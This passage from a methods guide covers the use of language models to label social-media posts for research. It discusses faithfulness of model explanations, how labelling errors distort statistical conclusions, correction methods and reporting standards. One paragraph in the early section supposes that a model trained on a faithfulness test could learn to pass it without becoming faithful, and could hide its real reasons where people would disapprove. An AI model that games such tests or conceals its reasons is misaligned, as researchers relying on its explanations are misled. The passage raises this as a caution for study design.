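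The improvement was also narrow. Training raised prediction accuracy by only about two percentage points on ordinary variations of a question, without planted cues. Training on cues did not help with these variations, nor did training on the variations help with cues. The combined detection score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

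In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) masked each word of a tweet in turn to find the one that most affected a model's sentiment label, then trained the model to name that word. Before training, masking the word named by a seven-billion-parameter model changed its label for 12% of the tweets. After training, this rose to 30%. In a separate sample, masking even the word that the researchers had identified as most influential changed only 34% of the labels, so there was little room for further improvement. When the same model sorted news stories by topic, its score fell from 25% to 20% after training.

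Admoni and colleagues trained models to prefer explanations that drew on the same words as their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The gain largely disappeared when they measured word importance with a different method.

A model may also learn to pass the test without becoming more faithful. Siegel and colleagues note that training on their measure could teach a model to fill its explanations with adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts those words. They also warn that a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of the real reason. To catch this, researchers would have to test a trained annotator on cues it did not see in training, including ones that readers would consider improper reasons for a label.

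## Using the labels in a statistical analysis and reporting them

A model can match human coders on 95% of posts and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion, because the result depends on how many posts the model gets wrong and which ones. If people label a random sample of the posts, the researcher can estimate the effect of the errors and correct for it.

### Why high agreement is not enough

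Suppose a researcher wants to know whether supporters of party A oppose the congestion charge more than supporters of party B do. A model labels 1,000 posts from each group. The table shows three invented outcomes, giving the share of posts labelled "against" first by humans and then by the model.

| The model's errors | Agreement | Party A | Party B | Difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
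| Reverses 10% of all labels at random | 90% | 50% → 50% | 30% → 34% | 20 → 16 points |
| Adds 100 "against" labels for party A | 95% | 40% → 50% | 40% → 40% | 0 → 10 points |
| Adds 100 "against" labels for party A | 95% | 35% → 45% | 40% → 40% | −5 → +5 points |

Random errors blur the real difference in the first row but do not hide it. In the other two rows, party A's name shifts the labels of 100 ambiguous posts towards "against", much as party names shifted labels in the Austrian experiment. All other labels are correct. The second row shows a difference where none exists (p < 0.001), although kappa is 0.90. In the third row, the difference changes direction. Labelling more posts would only make these false results look more certain.

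Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give the general rule for a linear regression in which the label is the outcome:

estimate from model labels = estimate from human labels + difference in average error

In the second row, the average error is +10 points for party A and zero for party B, so the false difference is 10 points. The formula does not include overall accuracy. If researchers instead use the label to predict something else, such as how often people share a post, the bias is more complicated.

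Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which the drug's true effect on a side effect was 1.0. Labels from an annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Labels from two annotators with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on whether the patient had taken the drug, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

One reanalysis used eight models to rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The human scores had given an estimated effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second reanalysis, of Russian television news, changing the model sometimes reversed the result.

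### How often conclusions change

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk across 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. The title refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Eighteen models, all at temperature zero, produced 13 million labels using several prompts per task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

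Each test was run twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one of the two results was significant, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

| Labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
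| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is a percentage of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the next two are percentages of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, with both groups weighted equally. It was about 31% for the strongest models. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by about 41% on average.

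High accuracy did not remove the risk of incorrect conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either. Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between the risk and agreement among the human coders. But they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed, which left many tasks with perfect agreement, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence that human agreement is uninformative about the risk.

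The 31% partly reflects the use of a strict significance threshold. If human labels give p = 0.049, changing a few of them can make the result non-significant, and a second team of human coders might also get a non-significant result. False differences were most common, at close to 70%, when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

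With the same data, someone could easily obtain a desired result by deliberately choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can produce the same kinds of false result without meaning to.

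### What reduced the risk

Larger models lowered the risk, but with diminishing gains. For Llama, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered it by about 14 percentage points, and moving from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by another 5. Using human-labelled texts to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. More detailed prompts and added examples made little difference once the analysis accounted for accuracy.

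Human labels protected best against false differences. With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%. Adding the model's uncorrected labels for the remaining texts raised it to at least 30%. Statistical correction lowered it again, in some cases to the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected analysis.

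That increase comes from accounting for uncertainty in the model's labels. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of these labels as if they were all correct, so it finds many differences, both real and false. When 1,000 human labels were available, using only those gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

### Correcting a share with human labels

The simplest correction, a form of prediction-powered inference, estimates the model's average error on a random sample and subtracts it. Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and marks 30% of them "against". People label a random 400 of the 10,000 without seeing the model's labels.

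| Human label | Model: against | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Other | 32 | 268 | 300 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The model wrongly adds 32 "against" labels and misses 12, so it overcounts by 20 posts in 400, or 5 percentage points:

corrected share = 0.30 − (32 − 12) / 400 = 0.25

To find the uncertainty, the researcher scores each wrongly added label as +1, each missed one as −1 and each correct label as 0. The variance of these scores is 44/400 − 0.05² = 0.1075, which gives a standard error of √(0.1075/400), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 22% to 28%.

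The 400 human labels alone also give 25%, but with an interval of about 21% to 29%. Without the model, people would have to label about 700 posts to get the narrower interval. Someone who used the model's labels without correcting them would report 30%, with an interval of 29% to 31% if the posts were a sample from a larger collection. That interval does not contain the corrected estimate.

The model's labels narrow the interval only if they are accurate enough. If the model had wrongly added 52 labels and missed 32, the correction would still be 5 points, but the interval would be slightly wider than the one from human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similar problem in data where models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's. PPI++, a refined method that adjusts how much weight the model's output gets, helped only marginally.

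### Correcting a comparison

A comparison between groups needs a separate error estimate for each group. In the second row of the party example, the model overcounts by an average of 5 points across all 2,000 posts. Subtracting 5 points from both parties would leave the false 10-point difference unchanged.

If people label 200 random posts from each party, they should find an average error of about 10 points for party A and none for party B. Subtracting these errors from the model's estimates leaves no difference between the parties, with a margin of about 6 points either way. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 10 points. Ludwig and colleagues extend this correction to regressions. The researcher runs the regression on the model's labels, runs it again on the human-labelled sample with the model's errors as the outcome, and subtracts the second coefficient from the first.

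Design-based supervised learning corrects each post's label before the analysis, using the formula

corrected label = g + (r / π) × (human label − g)

Here g is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other facts about the post, r is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the post was selected for human labelling. Suppose g is 0.8 and π is 0.04. If nobody labels the post, its corrected label is 0.8. If a person labels it "against" (1), the corrected label is 0.8 + 0.2/0.04 = 5.8, and if the person chooses another label (0), it is −19.2. These values make no sense for a single post, but they average out correctly over many posts, and the researcher can use them in a regression. The method also works when some kinds of post are selected more often than others.

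Studies differ on how much correction improves estimates compared with using human labels alone. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on the topics of bills in the US Congress, using samples of 5,000 bills, 250 of which people had labelled. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they were always more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

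*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two correction methods on four datasets. Both did better on average than human labels alone, and design-based supervised learning did best overall. But on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both the other method and human labels alone, and the team could not identify why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels.

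These results are compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues, who covered many more tasks, some with as few as 25 human labels, and counted significant results instead of measuring precision. A researcher can calculate both the corrected and human-only estimates from the same labels, and should plan to report both instead of picking one after seeing them.

### What the correction assumes

Correction does not require an accurate or unbiased model, but it does depend on how the researcher collected the human labels:

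- Every post in the collection must have had a known chance of selection, above zero. The cancer study's test posts would not qualify, because the researchers left out every post on which their models disagreed.
- The model must label the sampled posts with the same prompt and settings as the rest. Posts used to improve the prompt should stay out of the sample.
- The human labels must measure what the researcher wants to measure. If coders also react to party names, the corrected result will contain their bias.
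- The sample must contain enough posts from each group and enough examples of any rare label.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes the requirement that every human label is right. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error in the paper's experiments was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. The expert must also see some posts on which the coders agreed, so the method would not be valid for the many projects that send only disagreements to an expert.

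Saving the model's probability for each label can make the correction more precise. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using all the probabilities instead of only the top label affects how much a human-corrected regression gains from the model. With the probabilities, a post rated 0.51 for "against" counts differently from one rated 0.99.

Some researchers who have no human labels compare several models instead. Ludwig and colleagues argue that this is not an adequate substitute, because models share training data and tend to make related errors. If five models all overcount opposition among party A's supporters, their agreement makes the false result look robust.

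### Bounds for ambiguous posts

Correction assumes that each post has one right label, which is doubtful for posts that careful coders can reasonably read in two ways. For these, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range. The lower bound treats every ambiguous post as "no" and the upper bound treats every one as "yes":

lower bound = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ) Yᵢ

upper bound = (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ) Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

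Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are ambiguous and 2,200 of the others are against the charge. The share against is 22% if none of the ambiguous posts are against it and 32% if all of them are, so the range is as wide as the share of ambiguous posts. If two parties each have 10% ambiguous posts, the range for the difference between them is 20 points wide, which may be too wide to show which party is more opposed.

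A person can judge a random subset of the 10,000 posts for ambiguity instead of reading them all. For the rest, the researcher uses disagreement among several models as a rough indicator of ambiguity and corrects it with the same kind of formula as above. The person should count a post as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible, because missing ambiguous posts makes the range too narrow.

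The basic form of the method assumes that the labels of unambiguous posts are correct, so researchers still have to correct for model errors and add sampling uncertainty.

### Deciding which posts people should check

The methods described so far usually fix the number of human labels in advance. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead choose posts for human labelling one at a time. For each new post, they use the labels from several cheap models and the human labels collected so far to estimate how uncertain the human label is. Uncertain posts are more likely to be sent to a person, but every post has some chance. The calculation gives more weight to human labels on posts that were unlikely to be selected, which prevents the uneven selection from biasing the result.

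The researcher can check the interval after every label and stop once it is narrow enough. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checking would raise the risk of stopping on a wrong result, but these intervals account for the repeated checks.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on news headlines, of which people had labelled 55% as misinformation. To reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, the method needed 616 human labels on average, 17% fewer than the 742 needed by the best competing method. The guarantee depends on the random selection, not on the models' accuracy, but it assumes that the human labels contain no errors.

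The freedom to stop at any time makes the method much less efficient. A researcher who fixes the sample size in advance can get an ordinary interval of the same width from about 380 random human labels, without using a model. The method is therefore most useful when labels arrive continuously or when the researcher doesn't know beforehand how many are needed.

The choice of posts for human review also depends on the purpose. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends that people review texts on which models disagree, because these reveal gaps in the codebook. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, selecting items by model disagreement was markedly worse for estimating a share than selecting them uniformly at random. A project may therefore need one set of posts for improving the codebook and another for correcting the estimates.

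### What a paper should report

Of 85 methodological papers that Baumann and colleagues found recommending LLMs for annotation, 48 did not deal with validation. Readers need enough detail to judge both the labels and the conclusion drawn from them:

- For the labels, give the codebook, the number of posts with each label, and any information about the author that the model received.
- For the human benchmark, describe who the coders were, how the posts were selected and whether coders saw the model's output. Report agreement between coders before adjudication, and the model's errors for each label and each group in the analysis.
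- For the runs, list every model and prompt tried and explain how the final one was chosen. Add the records and the repeat-run results described in the section on temperature zero.
- For the analysis, show the uncorrected, corrected and human-only estimates with their intervals, and the results from other reasonable models and prompts.
- For the rationales, state whether the model wrote them before or after the label, how many people read, and which tests of faithfulness the researchers ran.

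Baumann and colleagues recommend publishing the human and model labels along with the code, and registering the hypotheses, models and prompts before the analysis. Registration matters most when a small change in the prompt could move a result across the significance threshold.

### Wording claims about rationales

What a paper can claim about rationales depends on how the researchers tested them. The examples below use the congestion-charge study.

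| What the researchers did | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|
| Read a random sample of rationales | "The rationales most often cited the cost of the charge." |
| Asked people to rate them | "Readers found the rationales convincing." |
| Changed the author's party and found an effect | "Changing the party changed 46 of 500 labels, compared with 10 in a rerun. Six of the 46 pairs of rationales cited the party." |
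| Changed the party and found no clear effect | "We did not detect an effect of party on the labels", followed by the interval |
| Changed a reason written before the label, which changed the label | "The label depended on this part of the written reasoning." |
| Tested whether rationales helped predict other labels | "The rationales improved predictions of the model's labels for similar posts." |

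If the researchers only collected and read the rationales, they can write "the model cited the cost of the charge" but not "the model chose 'against' because of the cost". They also can't conclude that party played no role just because no rationale mentions it.
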